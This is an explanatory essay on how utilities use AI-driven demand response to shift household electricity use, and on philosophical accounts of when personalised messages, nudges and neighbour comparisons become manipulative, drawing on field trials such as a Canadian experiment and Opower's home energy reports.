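# When AI that shifts household electricity use becomes manipulative

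## How AI shifts household electricity use

Demand response means changing when or how much electricity customers use to suit grid conditions. Utilities have bought it from factories for decades. They now also want it from homes, where each customer has little effect but millions together can substitute for a power station. Software makes this possible by sending messages to phones, setting defaults, varying prices, and adjusting thermostats, water heaters and car chargers. The industry calls this artificial intelligence (AI) when the software also predicts how each household will behave and the company revises those predictions based on the results.

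On the morning of a hot day, a typical programme sends customers a phone message saying that the utility expects heavy demand between five and eight. Households that use less electricity in those hours will earn a small reward. At five the programme raises the thermostat setting a few degrees, so the air conditioner runs less and the house slowly warms. At eight it restores the old setting. Anyone who gets too hot before then can reverse the change by pressing a button in an app. The industry calls the three-hour period an event and the reversal an override.

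Many customers hardly notice when their electricity company adjusts their thermostat. The Washington Post's *Why millions of Americans give up control of their thermostats* describes Ada Garcia, a Houston homeowner who saves about $25 a month by letting her company do this occasionally. During a grid crisis, power companies across Texas adjusted thermostats in thousands of other homes and paid shops, offices and data centres to use less electricity too. Demand fell by 2.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant.

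### Why peaks are costly

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every instant, so a utility needs enough plants and wires for the few hours of the year when demand is highest. Its customers pay for that equipment year-round. Utilities traditionally handled a peak by starting another gas plant, as Costo notes in a University of Chicago article, but demand response lowers the peak instead.

FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), the US federal energy regulator's yearly staff report, describes two episodes from the summer of 2025 that give an idea of the size of the effect. During a June heat wave, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., used demand response to cut its peaks by more than 4 gigawatts (GW), or roughly 2.5% of the demand of about 162 GW. In August, a substation near Baltimore failed.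 PJM says that demand response and a voltage reduction shrank the resulting blackout from a possible 1,200 megawatts (MW) to 20 MW for 28 minutes. Most of the customers behind such figures are businesses, but the same reasoning applies to homes.

FERC's definition of demand response covers customers who change their normal electricity use because the price changes or because someone pays them to use less. It leaves out messages that offer no financial incentive, which utilities now send to hundreds of thousands of homes at a time.

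### The chain, step by step

A field experiment in Canada covers nearly every step of the process. For *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) worked with a large utility and about 1,000 volunteer households for 17 months. The researchers scheduled three or four events a month for each household, choosing the dates at random for each one separately.

Outside an experiment, the first step in shifting household electricity use is to predict when demand will peak, usually from weather, the calendar and recent use. Machine-learning models, which fit patterns to past data instead of relying on hand-written rules, do this well because demand rises more and more steeply with heat. *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Utility Dive, lists demand forecasting among utilities' current uses of AI. It also quotes an expert who thinks the staff of most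 utilities could not trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it did or why. That is one person's judgment, but it matters for anyone who would audit the later steps.

**Choice of households.** The utility or an aggregator then decides which households to involve. An aggregator is a company that pools many households' flexible devices and sells the combined response. According to FERC, 128 million of the 167 million US electricity meters in 2023 recorded use at least hourly. A company can use these readings to estimate which homes have air conditioning or an electric car, which are on an overloaded part of the network, and which responded last time.

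Among the Canadian households that had to act for themselves, most responses were close to zero, and a few households accounted for nearly all of the total response, fairly consistently from one event to the next. Lower-income households tended to respond more. Bailey and colleagues did not use these differences to pick participants, but a selection model trained on past responses could end up favouring the same households.

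There are broadly four ways to shift household electricity use: messages, defaults, prices or rewards, and direct control of devices. The Canadian trial compared some of them. All households received notices 21 hours and 2 hours before each event, with an offer of money for using less. One group had to turn things down by hand. A second group could control baseboard heaters, water heaters or car chargers remotely from an app. For a third group, the utility adjusted the same devices itself, and households could override the change. Use fell by 5.3% in the first group, 4.8% in the second and 26.3% in the third. Roughly doubling the reward for big cuts produced no detectable extra response.

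Messages that offer no payment save less electricity per home but reach far more homes. *You, Too, Can Be a Virtual Power Plant!*, by Berelson, Sloan and Smith, describes a programme run by Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State. Two of the three work for Opower, the Oracle business that supplies the messages, and the third works for the utility. Customers receive messages unless they opt out. Before an event, a message gives the hours and some tips fitted to the household. The day after, a second message compares the household's reduction with that of similar homes. According to Opower's internal data, each household saves 0.6% to 1.5%, which adds up to at most 16.6 MW per event across as many as 450,000 households. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the Canadian ones, because the Canadians had volunteered and were earning money, but the gap is still large enough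 to explain why companies want control of the device.

At this step, machine learning chooses a method for each household, such as a text, a phone call or an earlier start to cooling. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can also write the message. Given a household's usage and past replies, it can write a different text for every customer at almost no cost, try several versions, and respond when the customer objects, which a utility's copywriters could not do for 450,000 homes.

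**Measurement.** Nobody can meter electricity that a household did not use. The company therefore estimates what the household would have used without the event, and this estimate is the baseline:

reduction = baseline − actual use during the event

In the Canadian trial, the baseline was the household's average use in the same hours over the previous five weekdays, excluding event days. The average household used 1.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour, or 5.4 kWh over a three-hour event. If a change in the weather would have raised its use to 7 kWh, and it cut back to 5.5, it would earn nothing because it was still above the baseline. A family that happened to be out for the evening would collect the full reward.

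The researchers did not tell customers how they calculated the baseline, because a customer who knew could raise it by using more power in the days before. This deliberate concealment was minor and had a respectable motive, so keeping something from customers does not by itself settle whether a programme treats them fairly.

A baseline is good enough for working out payments, but evaluators need a comparison group to learn whether the programme works. Opower's programmes withhold the messages from a randomly chosen set of customers. Bailey and colleagues compared households with each other and also compared each household's event days with its other days.

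**Update.** The results go back into the models, so the next event starts from better estimates of who responds to what. According to an earlier Utility Dive brief, a utility can use the aggregator Renew Home's portal to call on enrolled households in as little as five minutes and then see how the event performed. Renew Home also collects feedback from households to personalise later adjustments. The system's behaviour then depends on its objective, the quantity it is set to maximise. If that is kilowatt-hours avoided, a household's annoyance or confusion does not count unless it leads to an override.

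Some of this is not AI in a strict sense. The Canadian baseline was a plain average and the dates were drawn at random, yet the utility still cut load by a quarter in the homes it controlled. Machine learning adds precision about individuals, and that precision raises the question of manipulation most sharply.

### Who gains and who pays

Shifting household electricity use lowers peak demand, and the utility avoids buying some equipment. The programme's design determines how that saving is divided. Wood (2026), in *The Next Big Power Plant May Be in Our Homes*, summarises a model by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, of a utility with a million residential customers. In the model, the utility avoids about $65 million a year in costs. It pays $23 million to the households that take part and keeps $34 million in net savings, which Brattle assumes will reach all customers through lower rates.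 The remaining $8 million or so covers running the programme. Brattle produced these estimates for Everyday Electric, an aggregator that sells this service. Wood points out that nothing guarantees a utility will pass the savings on.

Advanced Energy United's *New Study Touts the Benefits of Virtual Power Plants in California* reports an older estimate for the state in which participants get $500 million a year, about nine-tenths of the money, and other customers get $50 million. By contrast, in Brattle's model the larger part reaches households through lower rates for all customers, though participants still come out ahead. Wood reports that payments and lower rates together offset 93% of participants' projected bill increase, against 57% for the average household.

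The aggregator earns the difference between what the buyer pays it for the capacity and what it passes on to households. Demand response revenue in PJM's markets, from all types of customers, reached $523.6 million in 2025, according to Utility Dive's newsletter.

The benefit to households is smaller and harder to judge. In the Canadian trial, a household earned one Canadian dollar for a 10% cut and two for a 30% cut. A household that matched the automatic group's 26% average would have earned a dollar an event, or three to four dollars a month, in exchange for some loss of comfort and control. Households that had to act for themselves also had to give the program their attention, and the best performers among them opened the app on more than half of all days. Bailey and colleagues describe the private gains as small and the social gains as potentially large, and suggest that people who ignore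 such offers may be quite reasonable.

A household's interest lies in its bill, comfort, time and control over what happens in its home. The public interest lies in fewer blackouts, cheaper electricity for everyone and, where demand response replaces a gas plant, less pollution. Sometimes the two coincide. KQED describes a couple in Richmond, California, whose water heater warms its tank in the morning when extreme heat is forecast, so they avoid the expensive hours and still have hot showers. The two interests diverge when a utility asks a household to accept a colder living room in exchange for a dollar. The utility may well have good reasons to ask, but it is asking for a contribution, so "save money" would be a misleading description.

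Renew Home's chief executive, Ben Brown, says in Latitude Media's *An alternative vision of residential flexibility for data centers* that homeowners agree to let the company control their devices, rather than to particular programmes. The company can therefore sell the same flexibility to a utility or to a technology firm that needs power for a data centre. Brown thinks the source of the money makes no difference to customers, who should see no change. That may be right about their comfort and rewards, but a customer who signed up to help prevent blackouts might still want to know who is paying.

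### The present scale

According to FERC, US utilities' residential programmes could have cut peak demand by about 9.7 GW in 2023, a little under a third of the potential reduction from all retail programmes. Brattle's *An Assessment of ERCOT's Proposed Residential Demand Response Program* (2026) gives 10 GW. Wood puts this capacity at about 1.1% of utilities' peak demand and reports that raising it to 4% would yield 35 GW.

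Estimates of participation vary. Berelson and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 7% of households enrolled. *No home left behind* (Glandt, 2026), written for the software vendor Uplight, puts enrolment at around 10%, and Brattle finds rates above 20% in some markets. Enrolment is low partly because some customers are reluctant to join. In one survey that Berelson and colleagues cite, 29% of customers objected to a thermostat programme because they did not want someone controlling their things, and 34% worried about comfort or convenience.

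Much of the recent growth comes through virtual power plants, which coordinate many home devices so that the grid can rely on them as it would on a power station. The largest residential one in the United States belongs to Everyday Electric, which grew out of Google's Nest thermostat business and the start-up OhmConnect. The company was called Renew Home until October 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*). It gives its capacity as more than 6 GW (Everyday Electric, 2026). In June 2026 it joined Tesla and the solar company Sunrun in offering 16 GW to technology firms and utilities, and in October it bought Smartcar, whose software connects to electric cars. It is less certain how much of such capacity would be available on a given afternoon. In the one test that St. John describes in *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home team up on massive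 16GW virtual power plant*, a little less than half of the company's available thermostats in PJM's area cut the summer peak by about 380 MW.

How these households joined matters more here than the gigawatts involved. Brown told Latitude Media that about 80% of customers opt in while setting up the device, and that only 20% of the load the company manages belongs to an existing utility or market programme. Walton (2026), in *Scaling residential VPPs could cut electric bill increases by half*, reports that Brattle now urges utilities to enrol customers through device makers. People may therefore agree to let a company steer their home's electricity use on one screen among many while installing a thermostat. A regulator who looked only at utility programmes would miss most of this company's customers.

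### Four kinds of influence

Four terms describe most of what happens along the chain. Persuasion gives people reasons or true information that they can weigh and reject, such as a text explaining that the grid is short of power tonight. A nudge, such as the comparison with similar homes, alters behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing prices much. A default is what happens if the customer does nothing, as when messages arrive until someone opts out. Coercion uses force or a serious threat to leave a person no acceptable alternative, such as cutting off a family's heating until it agrees to join a programme.

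Manipulation lies between honest persuasion and coercion. Philosophers broadly agree that it works through some fault in a person's deliberation, but disagree about which fault. A nudge, a default or a message full of true statements can be manipulative, but need not be. A utility that wants to lower peak demand will use all three, often on the same household on the same afternoon, and increasingly with software that selects whichever works best. The question is when this becomes manipulation, and how a utility, an auditor or a regulator could tell.

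## What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose that during an event on a hot evening, a utility texts its customers: "Your neighbours have already cut back tonight." In the true version of this message, the meters show that most homes on the customer's street have lowered their use since the event began. In the false version, the utility knows from the same meters that most have not. Nearly everyone would object to the false version. People disagree about the true one, along the same lines that divide philosophers over which fault in a person's deliberation a manipulator relies on.

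The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. Having failed to convince her with reasons, he might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, or lead her to doubt her own judgment. People could call any of these manipulation. What these tactics have in common is a separate question from whether and why they are wrong. Most philosophers therefore don't define manipulation as wrongful influence, since that would settle the moral question before anyone had looked at the facts. This means a utility could admit that a text message was manipulative and still argue that it was justified to avoid a blackout.

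### Getting around reason

The most familiar view is that a manipulator bypasses a person's reason instead of appealing to it. Subliminal advertising would be an example if it worked the way people imagine, with a flashed "Drink Coke" sending viewers to the shop before they had thought about it. Few everyday cases bypass reason so completely. None of Irving's tactics stops Tonya from thinking altogether, so anyone who holds this view has to broaden it to cover them.

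Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, examines what he calls the Bypass or Subvert View, which holds that manipulation necessarily either bypasses or subverts the rational capacities of the person being manipulated. These are, roughly, the abilities to keep one's beliefs logical, weigh options against one's own values, take in new information and act on one's judgment. One of his cases is a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He manipulates them, yet his plan depends on their reasoning, since they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

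Manipulators may subvert reason by keeping it from doing its job, which is to guide people towards what they have reason to do. This definition covers officials who interfere with the public's reasoning by frightening people before proposing a security law. It also covers a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment and tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would have insisted on it if he had said that 90% do. A definition that required interference would leave him out, because he only exploited a bias she already had.

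Gorin's best counterexample to this broad definition is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. Most voters oppose her climate policies, so she fills the rest of her platform with whatever polls well, argues for it persuasively, wins, and then aggressively carries out her emissions policies. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters acted on good reasons, yet she still seems to have manipulated them. He concludes that a manipulator, who cares only whether arguments work, can use even sound ones.

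A defender might reply that her arguments were innocent and that the manipulation lay in playing down how much the unpopular policy mattered to her. Massimo Renzo goes further and restates the view so that it no longer depends on bypassing reason. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons well. The victim then does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The second case fits energy programmes, where cutting back at the peak is often sensible and the doubt concerns why people do it. Noggle worries that such a definition is hard to assess until someone decides which kind of reason counts, because philosophers recognise many kinds, including moral and prudential, subjective and objective.

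### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from cases that seem to have little in common, including a swindler who poses as a policeman, Iago feeding Othello's jealousy, a charity that does not mention how much of its income goes on salaries, and an adult who sulks until his friend gives in. Noggle argues that in each case someone tries to lead another person astray. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers with ideal settings. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, their desires should match what they think they have reason to do, and their emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On his account, a person acts manipulatively by trying to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting.

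This explains well how a person can manipulate with the truth. The charity's leaflet can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true, and a red herring can be a fact.

Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own ideal, as with lying. A person lies by asserting what he believes is false, even if it turns out to be true, and manipulates by steering someone towards a state of mind he considers bad. On this view, a sincere influencer does not manipulate, so an engineer who honestly thinks that customers should be anxious about the grid could frighten them without manipulating them.

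Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, challenges this view with the example of Egon, who is convinced that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve him. Egon never steers anyone away from what he thinks is ideal for them, so on this view he can never manipulate. Noggle had already accepted a milder result of this kind. He wrote that some sulking children really believe they deserve the attention, and that such a child is selfish rather than manipulative. The reply is consistent, but I doubt it would satisfy a regulator, because a firm whose staff had talked themselves into believing that whatever suits the grid suits the customer would not count as manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna avoids the problem by using an objective standard for what counts as a faulty state of mind. His version gives less weight to intent to deceive and more to the customer's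 actual error.

Nagging raises a different difficulty because it involves no trick. Klenk gives another example without a trick in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, in which a husband tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has cooked. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a similar case, in which a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King place this sort of manipulation between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than a rational person could reasonably be expected to resist. Most writers who treat such pressure as manipulation claim only that it is one form among others.

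However, a good deal of honest pressure is also neither an argument nor a threat. A tariff under which electricity costs three times as much at six o'clock presses hard on a household, but few people would call it manipulation. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The tariff does not meet this condition, but a company does meet it if it works out which customers feel guilty most easily and sends them guilt-inducing messages. This is targeting on susceptibility, which means choosing whom to influence, or how, by their weakness to a technique rather than by the relevance of the content.

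Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. This definition, which he calls the Mistake Account, covers both trickery and pressure, since a false belief is a mistake and so is giving in to nagging while still thinking that one should refuse. It builds on his argument in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only when the target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgment.

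The claim about better judgment is the weak point. Klenk describes a student, Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in at a fraternity house because he needs the cheap room. If Taylor calculates that the room is worth the drinks, he has made no mistake, although the case looks like textbook peer pressure. Noggle could answer that the fraternity has set a condition, which Taylor has chosen to accept, and that it manipulates him only if he gives in against his own judgment. Noggle grants in the encyclopedia that it is still open to argument whether every successful guilt trip works through weakness of will.

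### Hidden influence

In 2012 Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, to see whether this changed the emotions they expressed. In *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein begins his chapter on defining the term with this experiment. The posts were real, and the experiment is hard to describe as pressure. It seems objectionable because users had no way of noticing it.

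In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that people are not conscious of how someone is influencing them and could not easily become so. Alan Strudler had earlier framed a similar idea as a causal test, which is whether the influence works only because the person is unaware of it. This test helps separate hidden influence from mere secrecy. For example, the researchers in the Canadian trial kept their baseline formula from customers, but customers' ignorance of the formula was not why they cut their use.

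Overt tactics challenge the view that manipulation must be hidden. People usually know when they are being guilt-tripped, and Noggle remarked in 1996 that someone can be aware of yielding to temptation and still be the victim of a manipulator. According to Werner, Susser and his co-authors reply that such open influence is either persuasion by bad reasons or coercion. Radim Bělohrad thinks that manipulators always hide their intentions, if not their methods, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither. A definition that requires secrecy therefore excludes nagging, which matters for software because an app can openly send a customer the same reminder nine times in an afternoon.

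### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks that all of these philosophers should ask what a manipulator fails to care about, rather than what he intends to do to the victim. On his account, manipulation is influence by someone who does not choose his method for how well it reveals reasons to the other person. The manipulator uses whatever gets the result, including sound arguments. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who argues well for protecting the environment but does not care about it. Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech without regard for whether it is true.

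He states the idea as two conditions that an honest influencer meets:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method, once chosen, does reveal reasons.

Anyone who violates either condition is being manipulative. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reasons to do, and to do it because they recognise those reasons. A photograph or a show of emotion can do this as well as an argument can.

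The account covers both the husband at lunch and the sulker who has no plan, since the sulker fails to care without intending anything. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* extends the same approach to recommender systems and generative AI, though philosophers dispute whether a system without intentions can manipulate. The account also fits a common commercial practice. A company that tries eight wordings on its customers and keeps the one that saves the most electricity would have kept that wording whether or not it helped anyone see why saving mattered.

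Klenk's account faces two objections. Read literally, its second condition classifies a utility as manipulative if it carefully explains the shortage and its customers happen to misunderstand. Klenk's conclusion mentions only the missing intention to reveal reasons, and the account is more plausible in that form. The other objection is that the account is too broad. Lovers and bantering friends seldom choose their methods in order to reveal reasons, and neither does someone who wears a good suit to an interview. Klenk accepts that many such people manipulate but denies that they all do wrong. He says manipulation is wrong where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. Calling someone manipulative in his sense therefore implies less blame than it ordinarily does, and most of the moral assessment still has to be made.

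### The neighbours message

The accounts give these verdicts on the invented text.

| Account | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Manipulative only if customers conform without thinking | Manipulative, if misleading people's reasoning counts as subverting it |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Manipulative only if the sender thinks the fact deserves less weight than customers will give it | Manipulative if the sender knows it is false |
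| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Manipulative only if it works through an error or against the customer's better judgment | Manipulative |
| Pressure | Mild pressure, more if others can see who has not cut back | The same pressure |
| Hidden influence | Depends on whether customers could easily learn why they received it | Manipulative |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Manipulative if the utility would have sent anything that worked | The same |

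If the claim about the neighbours is true, much depends on what their behaviour gives a household reason to do. It could be a reason to relax, because the shortage is smaller if most homes have cut back. It could also be a reason to join in, because fairness calls for doing the same share as others. A manager who sends the text because she believes in fairness is offering what she takes to be a relevant fact, so on Noggle's 1996 account she is persuading. If her successor thinks the neighbours' behaviour is irrelevant and sends the identical text because he knows that people hate to stand out, he is manipulating. Nobody could tell the two managers apart by reading the message, and Noggle concedes that his definition makes it very hard in practice to know whether a stranger has acted manipulatively.

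On the pressure account, it makes no difference whether the message is true, because a household feels the same discomfort at being the one that did not help. Pressure alone therefore cannot explain why the false version seems so much worse, so the account would have to add that deception is manipulative too. Klenk's verdict is also the same for both versions, but because the sender can be equally indifferent in each.

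The utility may send the false version by mistake, because it judges who has cut back against an estimated baseline. If a street's residents had gone to a football match, they would appear to have made a big effort to save electricity. If the utility believed its figures, it did not lie, and on Noggle's 1996 account it did not manipulate anyone. On Hanna's objective standard, the customers were still misled, because they ended up with a false belief. On Klenk's account, it matters whether the utility checks its baselines because it wants customers to have good reasons, or leaves them unchecked because the text works anyway.

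Suppose a utility's software sends one customer a true and friendly text because messages of that type have worked on her before, while the man next door gets one about his bill. She can read the text, but she could hardly discover that it was selected for her except by comparing phones with him. Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence, so the text is manipulative on their definition if the selection is part of how the utility influences her. I think it is part of it, because selecting the text for her is what makes it save more electricity than a randomly chosen one would.

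Some philosophers conclude that no definition will sort all the cases. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, that an influence can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. For the neighbours message, that would mean asking separately about the truth of the claim, the weight it invites, the pressure and the selection.

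### Why manipulation is wrong

In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who probably know less about those lives. He thinks Kantians and welfarists should be prepared to agree that manipulation is wrong.

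The welfare argument fits demand response fairly well. A utility knows the state of the grid but almost nothing about the household, such as whether someone has a fever or is cooking for twelve, and the household doesn't know the state of the grid. If the utility tells the truth, the household can decide using both kinds of knowledge, whereas manipulation wastes what the household knows about its own evening. But the argument doesn't cover influence that does no harm. If the neighbours text, chosen for its effect, saves a customer a dollar without making her less comfortable, a welfarist has little to object to, though a Kantian would still object.

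Sarah Buss objects to the Kantian answer, arguing that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices and that much manipulation, including in courtship, is benign or even valuable. One reply is that false information makes a person worse at reaching the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. Renzo instead thinks the insult is that a manipulator needs the victim's power to reason and uses it for his own purposes, even when his purpose is the victim's own good.

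In a 2023 paper, Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Her critics answer that she must then find such a right in every clear case. The false version of the neighbours message plausibly infringes a right against deception, which supports her view. The true version is harder for her to explain. It might infringe the neighbours' privacy, since the utility used their meter readings to influence somebody else. If it infringes no right, then on Gibert's view the utility did nothing wrong by manipulating the recipients, however cleverly its software chose them.

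Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes furthest and denies that manipulation is inherently bad. He argues that it is often a "social lubricant" that eases cooperation where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. That may well be true among friends at dinner, but it is less clear that it holds for a company with meter data on hundreds of thousands of homes. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship. Customers probably read a notice from their electricity company as a plain report, but would not read an advertisement that way.

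### Whether a good public purpose can justify it

Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. In Noggle's example, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, can learn its location only by manipulating her. One milder view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but a strong enough purpose can outweigh it. Another is that it is wrong *prima facie*, meaning that it is presumed wrong but some situations cancel the presumption completely, as the rules of a game do for a feint. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that manipulation is sometimes innocent, sometimes wrong but outweighed by other considerations, and otherwise simply wrong.

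The practical difference lies in what the influencer should do when an honest method is also available. If manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, Irving should use the honest method. This is demanding for a utility, because it nearly always has an honest method, though that method may cost more. It can tell people that the grid is short of power, pay them to use less, or adjust devices whose owners have agreed to it. In the Canadian trial, adjusting devices this way cut use by about a quarter.

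An emergency gives a utility its best honest message, though it might also seem to be the best excuse for manipulation. If blackouts will start in half an hour unless demand falls, customers have an excellent reason to turn things down, and the utility only has to tell them so. The temptation to manipulate is greater on an ordinary evening, when one home's contribution is negligible and the reward is a dollar, so honest reasons persuade few people. But the public benefit that might outweigh the wrong is also smallest then, and it is smaller still if the reduction is really for sale to a technology firm that runs a data centre.

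Gorin's candidate is a useful comparison because she pursued a good cause with good arguments. People who think she did wrong can accept that lower emissions were worth having and still say that her voters were entitled to decide that question themselves.

### Nudges and hypernudges

Thaler and Sunstein introduced nudges as gentle ways of helping people to choose better, and philosophers have argued since about whether nudges are manipulative. Nudges that only make information easier to understand are the simplest to defend, but someone still selects the information. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead people to think about health more than taste. The main dispute is over nudges that use biases or habits of attention, such as a doctor's choice between quoting survival and fatality rates, or a cafeteria manager's decision to put healthy food at eye level.

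Defenders of nudges often say that some arrangement of options is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

Noggle's own 1996 paper offers a better defence of nudges, arguing that no type of influence is manipulative in itself. Describing a famine vividly so that someone feels the sorrow it deserves is moral persuasion, even though it works on the emotions. By the same reasoning, a phone that buzzes at five to five to remind a customer of the evening price draws attention to something true and relevant. Klenk disagrees about the cafeteria, arguing that the manager is a manipulator, though a well-meaning one, for choosing the placement because it works. Gorin likewise objects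 that Noggle overlooked manipulation for the victim's own good. The argument over nudges is therefore largely an argument over definitions, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The usual excuse, that the nudge benefits the person nudged, is weaker for electricity, where the household is often contributing to everyone else's benefit.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that personalised software can influence people far more powerfully than an ordinary nudge. A salad placed in front of the lasagne stays there and looks the same to everyone, whereas software can use large amounts of data to continuously rearrange each person's options, based on that person's reactions and on patterns in the whole population. It also sends data back to its designer. Yeung called this a "hypernudge" and doubted that notice and consent were enough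 to make it legitimate.

Her argument undermines the defence that some arrangement is unavoidable, since a company that tests many arrangements on each customer and keeps the most effective has chosen it deliberately. It also strengthens the complaint about hidden influence, because any pupil can see the cafeteria shelf, but a customer sees only her own message, not the others the company could have sent. The claim about power is less secure because the Opower messages barely change what each household uses, although a weak influence can still be manipulative.

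Continuous personalisation does not always involve looking for weaknesses. A utility could learn which households own electric cars and send only them a tip about charging after nine. It could also learn which households most dread standing out and send them the message about the neighbours. Yeung's description fits both, but the tip would be just as useful to the car owners if they found out why they got it.

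## Personalised messages and social comparison

A message can change a household's electricity use by telling people something they did not know, reminding them at the right moment, showing them what others do, or arousing pride, guilt or fear. Many messages do several of these at once. A tip about charging after nine and a text comparing a household's use with its neighbours' work in different ways, even though they look much alike on a phone and a utility can judge both by how much electricity they save.

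Information most clearly influences people by giving them reasons, as when a customer learns that her dryer draws far more power than her lights. A reminder brings back a reason she already had while she can still act on it. This usually helps her, unless reminders come so often that giving in is easier than ignoring them.

Comparisons with other households are harder to classify as manipulative or not. If similar homes use a third less electricity, that is evidence that something in this house wastes it, but people also copy others without drawing that conclusion. Appeals to emotion are similarly mixed. Alarm at a real risk of blackout fits the facts, as sorrow at a famine does in Noggle's example, but guilt about a hot bath on an ordinary evening mostly does not.

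Practical advice to utilities tends to overlook these differences. *Applying behavioural insights to unlock residential demand flexibility* (Kacha, Muzi-Falconi and colleagues, 2024) is a guidebook for government bodies, including Ofgem, the British energy regulator. It recommends messages that are understandable, persuasive and appealing to their target group, and its examples list telling customers that many others have already acted alongside simplifying the text and correcting misinformation. The guidebook sensibly advises testing every strategy on a small sample first, but a pilot that measures only electricity use cannot show whether a message informed people or shamed them.

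### Home energy reports

By the mid-2000s, campaigns that told people what others do had a mixed record. Some campaigns against heavy drinking at American colleges had increased it. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) suspected that people move toward the average they are told about, so heavy drinkers would drink less and light drinkers more. They tested this on the electricity use of 290 households in San Marcos, California.

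The researchers read the meters themselves and hung two notes on each door, a week apart. Every note gave the household's recent daily use, the neighbourhood average for the same period and tips for saving electricity. On half of the notes, they also drew a happy face if the household was below the average or a sad face if it was above. The table shows the change in daily use over the week after the first note.

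| Note | Homes above the average | Homes below the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 1.22 kWh less | 0.89 kWh more |
| Average and face | 1.72 kWh less | 0.24 kWh more (not statistically significant) |

Three weeks after the second note, the light users who had seen only the average were still using about 1 kWh a day more than at the start, while electricity use among those who had also seen a happy face had not changed.

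Every household received a note, which weakens part of this result. Homes that use unusually large amounts of electricity in one fortnight tend to use less in the next, and homes that use unusually little tend to use more, even without a note. This would affect homes equally whether or not their note had a face on it, so the difference between the two groups of light users is the sounder finding.

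The face added no information to the two numbers. It worked through approval, and probably a little pride. The light users who used more electricity after seeing the average may have reasoned quite well, since they had learned that they were already doing more than their share. Schultz and colleagues treat the increase as destructive, which it is for conservation.

Opower put the comparison in letters that utilities could post to their customers. According to J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, the letters compared each home with 100 neighbouring homes with a similar floor area and the same type of heating, and gave advice on saving energy. By 2012, 85 utilities were sending them to 6.2 million households.

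*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed randomised trials of letters that compared a home's electricity use with its neighbours', with about 600,000 households in all. The average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would. A home that uses 30 kWh a day would save 0.6 kWh a day, which is what ten 60-watt bulbs use in an hour. The effect per home is small, but the number of households and the random assignment make it one of the best-established findings about energy messages. The households lived in single-family houses, mostly in the Midwest and on the West Coast.

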